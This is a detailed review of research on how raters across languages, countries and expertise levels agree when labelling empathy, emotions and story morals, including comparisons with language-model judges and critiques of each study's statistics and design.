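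The English raters could give any value between 1 and 4, while the Urdu raters used half-point steps. The English raters also had less practice, because they rated ten pairs rather than 300. The Urdu raters had no separate score for morals, so they may have counted a shared lesson as part of empathy. In the original English dataset, similarity in morals correlated more closely with empathy than similarity in events or emotions did. These differences could explain some of the increase in agreement, but it is less clear why practice or half-point steps would help with empathy and not with events.

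Alpha for events may be low simply because the raters had different ideas of what counts as a similar event. It is well below the correlation (0.21 against 0.31), which suggests that the raters ordered the pairs in similar ways but used different parts of the scale. A rater who gave low scores in general would have lowered alpha for empathy too, but the two measures almost match there, so the difference is probably specific to events. The guidelines allow fairly abstract similarities between events, and raters could reasonably disagree about how abstract a similarity can be.

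One way to separate these explanations would be to have the same four people rate stories that Urdu speakers wrote about their own lives. If their agreement on empathy stayed high, the language and setting would be the more likely cause. The highest alpha in the existing data is only 0.39, far below the conventional minimum of 0.67, so raters who shared a language and read about a familiar place still disagreed considerably.

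### Testing GPT-4o on stories it wrote

Manzoor and colleagues also used the Urdu ratings to test language models. GPT-4o's empathy scores correlated at 0.72 with the average of the four raters, compared with 0.35 with the gold labels for the full English stories. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, and from 0.36 to 0.49 for an OpenAI model that measures text similarity. Since all three correlations were higher for the Urdu pairs, those pairs were probably easier to judge, but GPT-4o's correlation rose by far the most.

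This test is circular because GPT-4o wrote the stories it judged. It probably conveys similarity between stories through cues that it also relies on when reading. It was not simply repeating its earlier scores, since the similarity it assigned while writing correlated at only 0.43 with the raters' average for empathy. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4o would judge stories by Urdu speakers.

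The paper takes the figure of 0.43 as a sign of human-like judgement, because it is close to the 0.42 between individual raters. But an average of four raters is more stable than one rater, so it is easier to match. If *r* is the correlation between individual raters and *k* is the number of raters in the average, a further rater of the same kind should correlate with the average at:

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

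For r = 0.42 and k = 4, this gives 0.56. A fifth rater would therefore probably predict the average better than the similarity GPT-4o intended, but worse than the scores GPT-4o gave when it read the finished stories.

### The same 400 events in six countries

The Urdu and English experiments used different stories, whereas *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) asked people in six countries about the same events. The team wrote 400 questions without emotion words, such as how you would feel if you did not tip a waiter or if a guest kept their shoes on in your home. They translated the questions from English into Arabic, Amharic, German, Hindi and Spanish, and native speakers checked the translations. At least five raters in each of the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia, Germany, India and Mexico then chose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and the majority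 vote became that country's gold label. These labels record what raters expect they would feel themselves rather than empathy with someone else.

Belay and colleagues compared the gold labels of each pair of countries. Agreement was highest (55%) when the Emirates was paired with either Ethiopia or Germany, and lowest (29%) between Germany and India. They identify India as the country whose labels diverge from the rest.

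Much of this pattern depends on how often raters chose neutral. The German gold label was neutral for 87% of the questions, and the Emirati label for 58%. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would be neutral for about 50% of the questions by chance (0.87 × 0.58). Germany and the United Arab Emirates were one of the two closest pairs of countries, but their observed agreement of 55% gives a Cohen's kappa of at most 0.09, barely better than chance.

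The low agreement between Germany and India has a similar cause. The two countries' labels matched on only 29% of the questions, even though 87% of the German labels were neutral. The Indian labels can therefore have been neutral for at most 42% of the questions. Indian raters must have named an emotion for most questions, while German raters rarely did.

There is also some evidence that the Indian labels differ in which negative emotion they name. With prompts in Hindi, GPT-4 predicted the Indian labels correctly 40% of the time. When Belay and colleagues merged anger, fear, guilt and sadness into one negative category, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 62%. For the American labels, it rose only from 60% to 67%. GPT-4 often predicted correctly that an event would feel bad to the Indian raters but chose the wrong negative emotion. This evidence is indirect because it compares the Indian raters with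 a model, not with raters elsewhere.

It is not clear which kinds of event divide India from the other countries. The questions fall into ten categories, including family relationships, dress and dining, but Belay and colleagues do not report agreement for each category. They list the labels for seven questions:

| Event | Countries and gold labels |
|---|---|
| You did not tip the waiter | Guilt in the US, Ethiopia, India and Mexico; neutral in the Emirates and Germany |
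| Someone insults someone's religion | Anger in the Emirates, Ethiopia and Mexico; neutral in the US, Germany and India |
| Someone wears black to a wedding | Sadness in the US; anger in Ethiopia; neutral elsewhere |
| You see a woman in small pants on the street | Sadness in the Emirates; anger in Ethiopia; neutral elsewhere |
| Someone joins a meeting ten minutes late | Neutral in the Emirates and Ethiopia; anger elsewhere |
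| Your parents arrange your marriage without asking you | Anger in the US and the Emirates; neutral elsewhere |
| You are accepted as a medical student | Neutral in Germany; joy elsewhere |

In the seven example questions, the countries disagree about religion, dress, punctuality and marriage, but at least one other country always gives the same answer as India. India and Germany agree on five of the seven but on only 29% of the full set, so the examples are a poor guide to where India differs.

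The last example raises doubts about the German labels, because it is hard to believe that most Germans would feel nothing on getting into medical school. The German raters may have tended to choose "neutral" whatever the event, or they may have understood the question differently. Either would lower their agreement with raters elsewhere who usually named an emotion.

Belay and colleagues also do not report how well raters within each country agreed, so the differences between countries have no baseline. Suppose that for every question, 60% of a country's people would choose one label and 40% another. A panel of five would reach the more popular answer 68% of the time, and two panels from the same country would reach the same answer only 57% of the time, which is about as high as the best agreement between countries in this study. A second panel in each country would show how much of the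 disagreement was due to chance.

The raters' backgrounds are also uncertain. The researchers selected raters by location on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assumed these raters were native to the country or had adopted its culture. They recruited the Amharic speakers locally because the site had too few.

### Scenarios chosen to divide cultures

In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of translated scenarios and looked specifically for cases where cultures differ. Their example is white lanterns, which suggest mourning in East Asia but may look peaceful or festive to people elsewhere. Native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili labelled each of 1,166 written scenarios with one of 14 emotions, with at least five raters per scenario. A further 400 scenarios came with pictures.

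Before anyone rated the scenarios, Dai and colleagues used three language models to predict the emotion for each one in each language. They discarded scenarios with the same predictions in every language. From each group of similar scenarios, they then kept the one with the greatest predicted difference. This is reasonable for building a hard test of language models, but it means the dataset cannot show how often cultures differ over ordinary events. It also probably misses differences the models did not predict.

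The Japanese raters' majority label was embarrassment for 326 of the written scenarios, compared with an average of 207 across the seven languages. Dai and colleagues think cultural norms probably explain such differences. That may be right, but the emotion words could also matter. If the Japanese word for the category covers more feelings than the English one, raters could choose it more often without feeling anything different.

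Happiness and contentment show how much depends on where one label ends and the next begins:

| Majority label | Spanish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 55 | 212 |
| Contentment | 261 | 153 |
| Both together | 316 | 365 |

When happiness and contentment are counted together, Swahili speakers differ only slightly in how often they expect them. They appear about four times as likely to expect happiness when it is counted separately, but much of that gap seems to come from how the raters divided pleasant feelings between two words with similar meanings.

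Two new raters per language labelled 100 of the written scenarios, and Dai and colleagues compared their labels with the existing majority labels. The alphas were high, ranging from 0.79 for Arabic to 0.93 for Spanish. Majority labels are more stable than the labels of individuals, so these alphas are not comparable with those of the Urdu raters. For about four in five of the written scenarios, some of the original raters had chosen a different emotion from the majority.

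### Response style as a rival explanation

The clearest case for suspecting response style comes from a study of technology rather than texts. In *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026) translated a questionnaire about how empathic a system seems into Chinese. People rate ten statements, such as "The system considered my mental state", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

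The researchers recruited 200 people in mainland China and compared them with 200 people who had earlier completed the English version. Each person watched one of four short videos. Two showed companions designed to be empathic: a robot for playing games and a voice assistant for work. The other two showed ordinary apps for the same purposes. Fifty people in each group saw each video.

| Video | English median | Chinese median | English median ÷ 4 + 55 |
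|---|---|---|---|
| Game companion (empathic) | 81 | 74 | 75 |
| Work companion (empathic) | 70 | 76 | 72 |
| Game app (not empathic) | 35 | 60 | 64 |
| Work app (not empathic) | 14 | 58 | 59 |

The two groups gave similar ratings to the empathic companions, but the Chinese group rated the ordinary apps much higher. Schmidmaier and colleagues compared the groups using Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are if the groups differ than if they don't, or the reverse. The apps' overall scores were more than 1,000 times as likely if the groups differed. The data for the companions were only about two to four times as likely if the groups didn't differ, which is weak evidence that they rate companions the same.

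Schmidmaier and colleagues offer three explanations, the first of which is response style. They cite research that found East Asian respondents use the middle of a scale more than North Americans do. In another study they cite, Chinese respondents were less likely than British ones to strongly disagree with statements, but just as likely to strongly agree. This pattern would raise the apps' ratings and leave the companions' unchanged.

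A preference for the middle of the scale cannot fully explain the difference. The typical rating of the work app was 14 in the English group and 58 in the Chinese group, and softening a strong disagreement would not move a rating past the midpoint. But if the Chinese participants also tended to agree with statements in general, the two tendencies together could produce the pattern.

The last column of the table illustrates this by applying one rule to all four videos. The rule shrinks the differences between the English medians to a quarter of their size and raises the result, which brings it within four points of every Chinese median. Because the rule has two adjustable numbers and there are only four medians, the close fit is weak evidence that people used the scale this way. But it shows that one habit, applied to every video, could make two groups differ only where ratings are low. Schmidmaier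 and colleagues argue that a translation error would shift all four ratings equally. Their argument rules out a constant shift, but not a habit of using a narrower part of the scale.

The second explanation is that the two groups were recruited differently. The English group came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants, and the Chinese group came from a commercial panel, because Prolific had too few people in mainland China. If more people on one panel moved the sliders without much thought, that panel's ratings of the four videos would also be closer together. Members of the English group lived in 20 countries, mostly in Europe, so they don't represent a single culture either.

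The third explanation is cultural. Schmidmaier and colleagues suggest that a lack of empathy is more open to interpretation than its presence, so people fall back on expectations learned from their culture. If so, the groups would still differ over the apps if researchers recruited them in the same way and corrected for response style. Nobody has run that test. The study did not measure how people generally use rating scales, and Schmidmaier and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the cultural difference.

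They also checked statistically whether the ten statements relate to perceived empathy in the same way in both languages, and the results were acceptable. This check can reveal a badly translated statement, but it may not detect a response style that affects all ten statements about equally, because that looks the same as a real difference in perceived empathy.

Response styles also affect non-numerical labels, as the German preference for "neutral" may show. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examines labels from three raters, who could assign up to three emotions to each of 1,677 short passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Two raters gave 3,294 and 3,135 labels, and the third gave 200. The alphas for individual emotions ranged from 0.09 to 0.28, but leaving a passage blank doesn't show that a rater interpreted it differently.

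According to *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), which describes the same labels, the three raters were women in their mid-20s with different cultural upbringings. Their disagreement cannot be attributed to culture because, with only one rater from each background, a cultural difference cannot be distinguished from a personal habit or unfinished work.

Öhman and colleagues describe a way to measure how sparingly or freely a rater applies labels when many raters label the same texts. For each text, they compare the number of emotions the rater chose with the average for the other raters, then average the differences over many texts. When raters also score intensity, the researchers separate disagreement about whether an emotion is present from disagreement about how strong it is. If raters in two countries agree that a story is sad but those in one country give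 lower scores for sadness, response style is a plausible reason.

### Text, rater and country

To attribute a difference in labels to culture, researchers need to know whether it comes from the language of the text, the language of the rater or the country where the rater grew up. Each of the comparisons above changes more than one of these:

| Comparison | Same material for every group? | What changes between groups |
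|---|---|---|
| Urdu and English story pairs | No | Language, setting and author of the stories; scale and training |
| 400 events in six countries | Yes, in translation | Language and country; for Ethiopia, also recruitment |
| Emotional scenarios in seven languages | Yes, in translation | Language of the text and of the rater; probably country |
| Chinese and English ratings of technology | Yes, with a translated soundtrack | Language, country and recruitment |

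Larger datasets do not solve this problem if the texts also differ between languages. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) provides emotion labels for nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages. The Algerian Arabic texts come from a translated novel, the Yoruba ones from news and the English ones from social media. The number of raters per text ranges from two for Tatar to as many as 30 for English. If Yoruba raters choose joy less often than English raters, that may be because news is less joyful. The collection is valuable for training models in languages that had few emotion labels, but it was not a controlled comparison of cultures.

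Studies also need to distinguish the writer's country from the reader's. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) does this with 5,250 accounts of emotional events by people in 15 countries, all in English translation. It used six language models instead of human raters and told them to answer as a person from each of the 15 countries. The writer's country affected accuracy more than the country the model was told to adopt. GPT-4o identified the writer's emotion about 75% of the time overall, but about 62% of the time for accounts from China and Zambia.

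These results do not show how people in the 15 countries would read the accounts, because telling a model to answer as a Zambian may hardly change its answers. Poorer translations could also make some accounts harder to interpret. But the design would work well with human raters. If people in every country read accounts from every country, researchers could tell whether some accounts are hard to interpret for everyone or only for outsiders.

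Researchers would need other comparisons to separate the effects of language and country. They could test the effect of the text's language by randomly assigning bilingual people in one country to read a story in either of their languages. They could test the effect of country by giving the same Spanish text to native speakers in Mexico and Spain, and the effect of the rater's first language by asking people in India who grew up speaking Hindi or Tamil to rate the same English text. In each case, they would need to recruit all the groups in the same way and include at least two panels from each group.

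## Empathy rated by experts, crowdworkers and ordinary readers

If raters disagree about empathy because they lack a clear definition or training, better instructions and more experienced raters should remove most of the disagreement, whichever countries the raters come from. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) helps test this by comparing communication experts, crowdworkers and language models on the same 200 conversations. The experts agreed with each other much more than the crowdworkers agreed with the experts. But the crowdworkers' ratings were closer than the experts' to those of the people who had asked for support, so the experts were not obviously the better judges.

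### Four sets of questions

Kumar and colleagues took 50 English conversations from each of four datasets. In each conversation, one side describes a personal problem and a human supporter replies. They used the questions that came with each dataset. EPITOME is Sharma and colleagues' scheme.

| Framework | Conversations | What raters judge | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short chats between crowdworkers about an emotional experience | Whether the replies show understanding of the person's feelings, are relevant and are fluent | 1–5 |
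| EPITOME | Posts and replies from mental health forums on Reddit | Whether the reply expresses warmth or concern, explores the person's feelings and communicates understanding | 0–2 |
| Perceived Empathy | An account of a difficult situation and one written reply | Whether the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen; how much emotional support, practical advice and effort it contains | 1–7 |
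| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats with a simulated partner about a problem at work | How far the supporter validates emotions, encourages the partner to say more, paraphrases to show understanding, gives unsolicited advice, shifts the focus to themselves and dismisses emotions | 1–5 |

This makes 21 questions. Each expert rated 50 conversations per question, for a total of 1,050 ratings. The experts were two senior communications professors and a junior scholar whom one of them had trained, and all three co-wrote the paper. The 2,844 crowd ratings came mostly from the original datasets. Three language models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced another 3,150 ratings in total. These agreed fairly well across models (median alpha 0.60), so Kumar and colleagues used only Gemini's ratings in the main comparisons.

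The experts received a brief overview and the same questions as the crowdworkers. Communications researchers usually have raters practise together until they reach a minimum level of agreement. Trained raters using another empathy scheme have reached an alpha of 0.73. The experts here had a median alpha of 0.55, which Kumar and colleagues treat as a lower limit on what experts can achieve.

### Which questions the experts agreed on

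The table shows weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for rating scales that penalises disagreements by the square of the gap between two scores. The expert column gives the median kappa across the three pairs of experts. The other columns compare the experts' median score with the crowd's average and with Gemini's score.

| What raters judged | Between experts | Experts and crowd | Experts and Gemini |
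|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Exploring feelings (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself (Lend an Ear) | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Encouraging the partner to say more (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Unsolicited advice (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Effort (Perceived Empathy) | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Emotional support (Perceived Empathy) | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
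| Six feelings, such as understood and seen (Perceived Empathy) | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.14 to 0.20 | 0.45 to 0.63 |
| Warmth or concern (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Understanding of feelings (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Relevance (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
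| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Communicating understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Fluency (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Reported median, all questions | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The experts agreed most on behaviour they could point to in the text, such as giving advice or asking a question, and less on whether a supporter had shown understanding. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to how clear the rating questions were. Raters can see in a transcript that a supporter asked a question, but they have to guess the intention behind a reply.

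This explanation fits the top of the table better than the middle. Raters who share a standard can evidently agree on loosely worded questions, since the experts' agreement was 0.55 on "seen" and 0.57 on "accepted". They also agreed more on whether a reply would make someone feel validated (0.65) than on whether a supporter had validated their partner's emotions (0.39). For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, the experts' other answers accounted for more than 90% of the variation in their ratings. They were probably giving the same overall impression of each reply in answer to several questions.

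A single rater can also produce a low agreement figure. On whether a reply communicates understanding, two of the experts agreed at 0.62, but the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. Three raters are too few to show whether the question is unclear or one rater is unusual. The figures are also imprecise because they rest on 50 conversations. A kappa of 0.58 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.74, so small differences in the table mean little.

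Agreement also depends on how severe the person's concern is. In *Incongruent Positivity* (2025), raters looked for misguided positivity, meaning cheerful replies that misjudge the other person's distress. Their kappa was 0.88 for mild concerns and 0.31 for severe ones. Kappa for another label, reframing the problem, fell from 0.82 to 0.31, but this drop is less convincing. When at least one rater applied that label, both did so 75% of the time for mild concerns and 72% for severe ones, so kappa may have fallen mainly because the label was more common in severe cases. For misguided positivity, the same share fell from 90% to 49%, which suggests that raters found the severe cases harder to judge.

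### Why the crowdworkers differed

The crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers credited supporters for good intentions, while the experts judged the words. In one Lend an Ear chat, the supporter says "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the partner's trouble as something everybody has. One crowdworker agreed, but three others cited the same remark as validating emotions, encouraging the partner to say more and showing understanding.

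In 48% of the conversations that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. As many as 11 crowdworkers rated some conversations, which gave more chances for one to take the opposite view, but the pattern fits the low kappa of 0.12 for dismissing emotions.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that training crowdworkers does not close the gap with experts, citing EPITOME, whose freelance raters had training beforehand. On exploring feelings, the freelancers' agreement with the experts was 0.51, below the experts' 0.76 agreement with each other. Averaged over all three EPITOME questions, however, the freelancers' agreement with the experts was 0.53, close to the experts' own 0.55 and above the 0.23 to 0.35 for crowdworkers on the other frameworks. (Kumar and colleagues report 0.46 for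 the experts, but their averages for all four frameworks match the figures for only one of the three pairs of experts.) Training may not be the whole reason for the freelancers' higher agreement, because the conversations and scales also differed between frameworks, but the results do not show that training is useless.

Some of the remaining gap may come from how understanding is defined. One reply to a forum user who felt alone included the words "I reconnected with an old friend". A freelancer cited these words as strong evidence of understanding, while the experts found only weak evidence, in a different phrase. Kumar and colleagues treat the freelancer's choice as a mistake because the words do not directly address feelings. But the guidelines of Sharma and colleagues count describing a similar experience as a strong way to communicate understanding, so the freelancer may have followed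 them correctly. This difference in definition could also help explain why the freelancers found strong communication of understanding in 50% of the EPITOME conversations and the experts in only 20%.

The researchers gave Gemini more help than the crowdworkers. Its instructions explained what the researchers considered good support, such as acknowledging feelings before offering solutions, and included three expert-scored examples from each dataset. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes the models as almost as good as experts and much better than non-experts. The advantage over non-experts may come partly from these instructions. If so, that would support the view that clear standards and examples raise agreement.

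Kumar and colleagues also compared Gemini with the experts' median rather than with single experts, and found agreement of 0.60. This is somewhat low for an expert. By the formula used above for the Urdu raters, a fourth expert who agreed with each of the others at 0.58 would agree with their average at about 0.68. Gemini did worse than the crowd on relevance, fluency and warmth, and its agreement with the experts was only 0.17 on dismissing emotions, where a missed case could do the most harm.

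### One word, several definitions

EPITOME can reward a supporter for describing a similar experience of their own, but Lend an Ear treats shifting the focus to oneself as a fault. A supporter who talks about their own loneliness could therefore score well in one dataset and badly in the other, even if every rater followed the instructions.

Lahnala and colleagues found many such differences among the 18 labelling tasks they examined. In some tasks, raters label the specific behaviours named in the definition of empathy. In others, the definition is detailed but raters give only one score. For a dataset of condolences from Reddit, for example, two raters learned to compare how the writer and the person in distress saw the situation in six respects, including who was responsible and how much control anyone had, and then gave a single score from 1 to 5. Two raters could give the same score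 for different reasons, and if their scores differed, the dataset would not show which of the six respects they disagreed on.

Other tasks label something related to empathy, such as the speaker's emotion. Most of the labels that Lahnala and colleagues used from Empathetic Dialogues do this, although many researchers use the dataset to build empathetic chatbots. Training a model on one task rarely improved its predictions on another and often made them worse. Models trained first on another task never did significantly better on the tasks that reduce empathy to a broad label. These experiments do not show that a better definition would make raters agree.

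### When readers rate their own empathy

Even with a shared definition of empathy, readers can feel differently about the same story. In *HEART-felt Narratives*, participants each read one of 874 personal stories and rated how much empathy they felt. They then answered questions about their general tendency to empathise (trait empathy), how absorbed they had been and whether they had been in a similar situation. Absorption was the strongest predictor of empathy, but readers also felt more empathy if they had higher trait empathy or had experienced something similar. Vivid descriptions of emotion had a stronger effect on readers with high trait empathy.

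A statistical model fitted the ratings better when it grouped readers by age, sex, ethnicity and trait empathy (p = 0.002). This is evidence that the groups differ, but the p-value doesn't measure how much. The paper also reports that the spread of ratings for the same story was significantly above zero, which is weak evidence because any disagreement, even from careless answers, makes the spread positive.

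Response style could explain some of the link with trait empathy, since people who tend to choose high numbers will report more empathy both in general and for the story. Because each participant rated only one story, the study cannot separate this habit from a real difference in feeling. Participants also answered the question about similar experiences after rating their empathy, and being moved by a story may make it seem closer to their own lives.

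For *Empathy Prediction from Diverse Perspectives* (2025), Chen, Carter and colleagues asked 1,157 people in the United States to describe a place where they felt safe or welcome. Each person then read one, three or five accounts by people who had felt unsafe or excluded in a similar kind of place, and rated their empathy for each writer on a scale up to 100. The standard deviation averaged 23 among ratings of the same story and 13 among ratings by the same person. Most people rated only a few stories, which lowers the second figure, but not by enough to account for the difference.

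The ratings depended more on the rater than on the story. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict each rating. When the model received only the story being rated, its predictions had a correlation of 0.02 with the real ratings. Adding the rater's own story raised the correlation to 0.40, and also adding the EmpathicStories labels to the training data raised it to 0.48.

The correlation was 0.55 for raters whose other ratings the model had seen in training, but only 0.13 for new raters. The rater's story seems to have helped largely by identifying the rater, which let the model use that person's tendency to give high or low scores. This is therefore weak evidence that a person's outlook explains their empathy. The scoring tendency could reflect a response style, a generous temperament or both. Adding age, gender, income and other demographic details made almost no difference.

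Chen and colleagues then had more than 200 new people rate two stories on each topic and took the difference between the two ratings, which removes the effect of a person's general level of empathy. On average, people felt less empathy for the stories that the model had ranked lower for them. This is better evidence that raters' own accounts can be used to learn something about their sympathies, although each comparison had only about 10 to 20 ratings.

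### Experts or recipients

Experts may rate a reply highly even when the person who asked for help feels unheard. The Perceived Empathy dataset includes ratings from the people who received the replies. On the six questions about how the reply made them feel, their scores had a median agreement of 0.33 with the crowdworkers' scores and only 0.11 with the experts'. This suggests that untrained raters can better tell a company whether its users feel understood than professors of communication can.

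Kumar and colleagues warn that the match may be superficial. Recipients mostly chose 5, 6 or 7 on the seven-point scale, perhaps out of politeness, and crowdworkers also scored generously. Strict scoring alone could lower the experts' kappa. Correlations would show whether the experts also misjudged which replies helped. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that lay people and experts value similar things. Its participants reliably recognised replies that met expert criteria as expressing more empathy.

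Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, wanted to identify, before a doctor replies, which patients' questions call for empathy. They chose raters without medical training, citing research in which doctors' ratings of their own empathy did not match their patients'. They also cite findings that doctors often miss openings for empathy because they are concentrating on the diagnosis.

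The two raters were a man with a computer science degree and a woman with a master's degree in linguistics, both from Pakistan. They practised on 200 questions in three rounds and discussed their disagreements after each round. They then independently labelled 1,296 questions for whether each one called for an emotional reaction (kappa 0.52) and whether the doctor should express understanding of the patient's feelings or experience (kappa 0.40). In one case, the woman saw distressing uncertainty in a question about pain and the menstrual cycle, while the man saw a request for facts.

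Lay raters stand in for patients but can lack knowledge that a patient has. Randhawa and colleagues reviewed 25 questions that GPT-4o, but neither rater, labelled as describing serious symptoms that called for an emotional reaction. They agreed with GPT-4o's label in ten cases, including one about complications after a liver transplant, and with the raters' in 11. A transplant patient would not need medical training to know that the situation was frightening. Ratings from the patients themselves, or from people who have had the condition, would best match the patient's view.

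### What training can fix

Training helps most when raters have misunderstood the rule or lack a fact. In *HEART-felt Narratives*, two experienced raters had an alpha of 0.04 on how vividly a story described bodily sensations, even though the category sounds concrete. They were confused when several characters had sensations, and an instruction about whose sensations to count could have solved much of the problem. A short explanation of serious illnesses would have helped the raters of the health questions, and crowdworkers could learn why "we all wish things were different" may sound dismissive.

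After three rounds of practice, the two raters still disagreed about implied distress. Randhawa and colleagues reviewed 50 questions from the two categories that caused most of these disagreements and found that in more than half, a reasonable reader could either infer distress or see a purely factual request. Further training could have made the raters agree, but only by giving them a convention for labelling ambiguous questions.

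Removing disputed cases has a similar effect. To train and test their prediction models, Randhawa and colleagues kept only questions on which both raters agreed, which excluded 24% of the questions for emotional reactions and 31% for understanding. Their best model then scored 0.92 and 0.87 out of 1, respectively. Those scores measure how well it handles questions that two people found clear, but a hospital would also receive questions on which raters would disagree.

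A study could test whether training improves raters' judgement or only makes them agree more. It would collect ratings from the people who received each reply, then randomly assign new raters to be trained or not. If the trained raters agreed with each other more than the untrained raters did and also predicted the recipients' ratings better, they would have learned something about empathy. If only their agreement improved, the training would have taught them a convention. Ratings of a reader's own feelings, as in *HEART-felt Narratives*, contain no errors of judgement for training to correct, and training people to report the same amount of empathy would erase the differences that the study set out to measure.

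## The morals that readers in fourteen languages draw from the same stories

Readers who write the moral of a story have more freedom than raters who score empathy on a predefined scale, because they choose both the lesson and its wording. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper collected 588 morals for the same 14 stories from speakers of 14 languages. Two readers who shared a language wrote only slightly more similar morals than two who did not.

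### Every story in every language

The stories are plot summaries of 14 novels, one each from Italy, Germany, France, Poland, Japan, Israel, Brazil, Sweden, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Egypt, Hungary, Korea and the United States. The American novel, *Time for the Stars*, is about twin brothers who communicate by telepathy after one of them leaves Earth on a starship. Each summary is 300 to 500 words long in English. Wu and Piper machine-translated every summary into the other 13 languages, which gave 196 versions, and recruited three readers for each version on Prolific. They selected readers by fluency and country of residence and kept only answers from people who passed a comprehension question.

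In this crossed design, every group of readers gets every story. This avoids the problem with *BRIGHTER*, whose texts differ between languages. For example, all 14 groups read the Korean novel, so its origin cannot explain why the morals they draw from it differ. A habit that Korean readers bring to the Korean novel should also show up when they read the 13 foreign novels. However, the design does not separate language from country, because each language represents only one culture.

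### Measuring the similarity of two morals

Wu and Piper compared the morals using text embeddings. An embedding model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, and is meant to give sentences with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two of the three embedding models, LaBSE and a version of MiniLM, handle many languages and can compare a Korean moral directly with an Italian one. The third handles only English, so GPT-4o first translated all the morals into English.

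Each story has 42 morals, which form 861 pairs. In 42 of these pairs the two readers share a language, and in 819 they do not. Wu and Piper analysed the pairs with a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for groups in the data. In simplified form:

similarity = baseline + effect of sharing a language + effect of length + story + language pair + embedding model + error

The terms for story, language pair and embedding model are adjustments, because one story may have a more obvious lesson than another, some languages are closely related, and some embedding models generally give higher scores.

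Morals in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Sharing a language raised similarity by 0.011 (p = .054). Three extra words in the average moral raised it by about as much (0.012), according to a regression table in the paper's appendix.

Similarity varied widely from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Two readers who share a language would therefore write more similar morals than two who don't about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The p-value implies a 95% interval of about zero to 0.022 for the difference in average similarity between the two kinds of pairs, and a difference of 0.022 would raise the 52% only to 54%.

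The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation is associated with language and country. If all vectors have length 1, the average similarity between readers measures how much their morals have in common. Readers across all languages share 0.42, those with the same language share a further 0.011, and the remaining 0.57 is individual. Language and country account for about 2% of what is not common to everyone (0.011 / 0.58). The individual part includes differences in wording, since two people rarely phrase the same lesson identically. If half of it were wording, excluding that half would raise the share for language and country to about 4%.

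The statistical significance of the difference is less clear than its size. The appendix table, which may come from another version of the analysis, gives p = .005 for a difference of 0.010. Both p-values may be too low because the regression has no term for the individual moral. Each moral belongs to 41 pairs, so one unusual answer lowers 41 similarities at once.

Readers drew different morals from the Dutch detective novel. An English-speaking reader wrote "Trust your gut, you may be right", while an Arabic-speaking reader warned that anyone can be mistaken, however sure they are. Czech and Japanese readers also wrote that experienced people make mistakes. A French reader thought some truths are better left unsaid, and a Korean reader wrote that not knowing is sometimes a remedy. Each of these morals is one reader's answer, but the similar ones did not come from speakers of neighbouring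 languages.

### Translation and machine-written answers

Machine translation could blur differences between readers or create new ones through errors. Wu and Piper compared pairs of readers who read a story in its original language with pairs who read it in translation, and found no significant difference (p = .213). Only 42 pairs shared an original, so this check is too imprecise to settle the matter. With a standard error of 0.021, translation could have lowered similarity by almost 0.07 or raised it by 0.015, and either change would be larger than the effect of sharing a language. The check also cannot show whether translation makes readers in different languages more alike, because only one group per story read an original.

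Some readers probably used AI, although they were asked not to. Wu and Piper looked for morals unusually similar to language models' answers, inspected them by hand, and replaced about 12% of all morals. One rejected moral, that letting go of a loved one is the greatest act of love, was worded almost the same as GPT-4o's.

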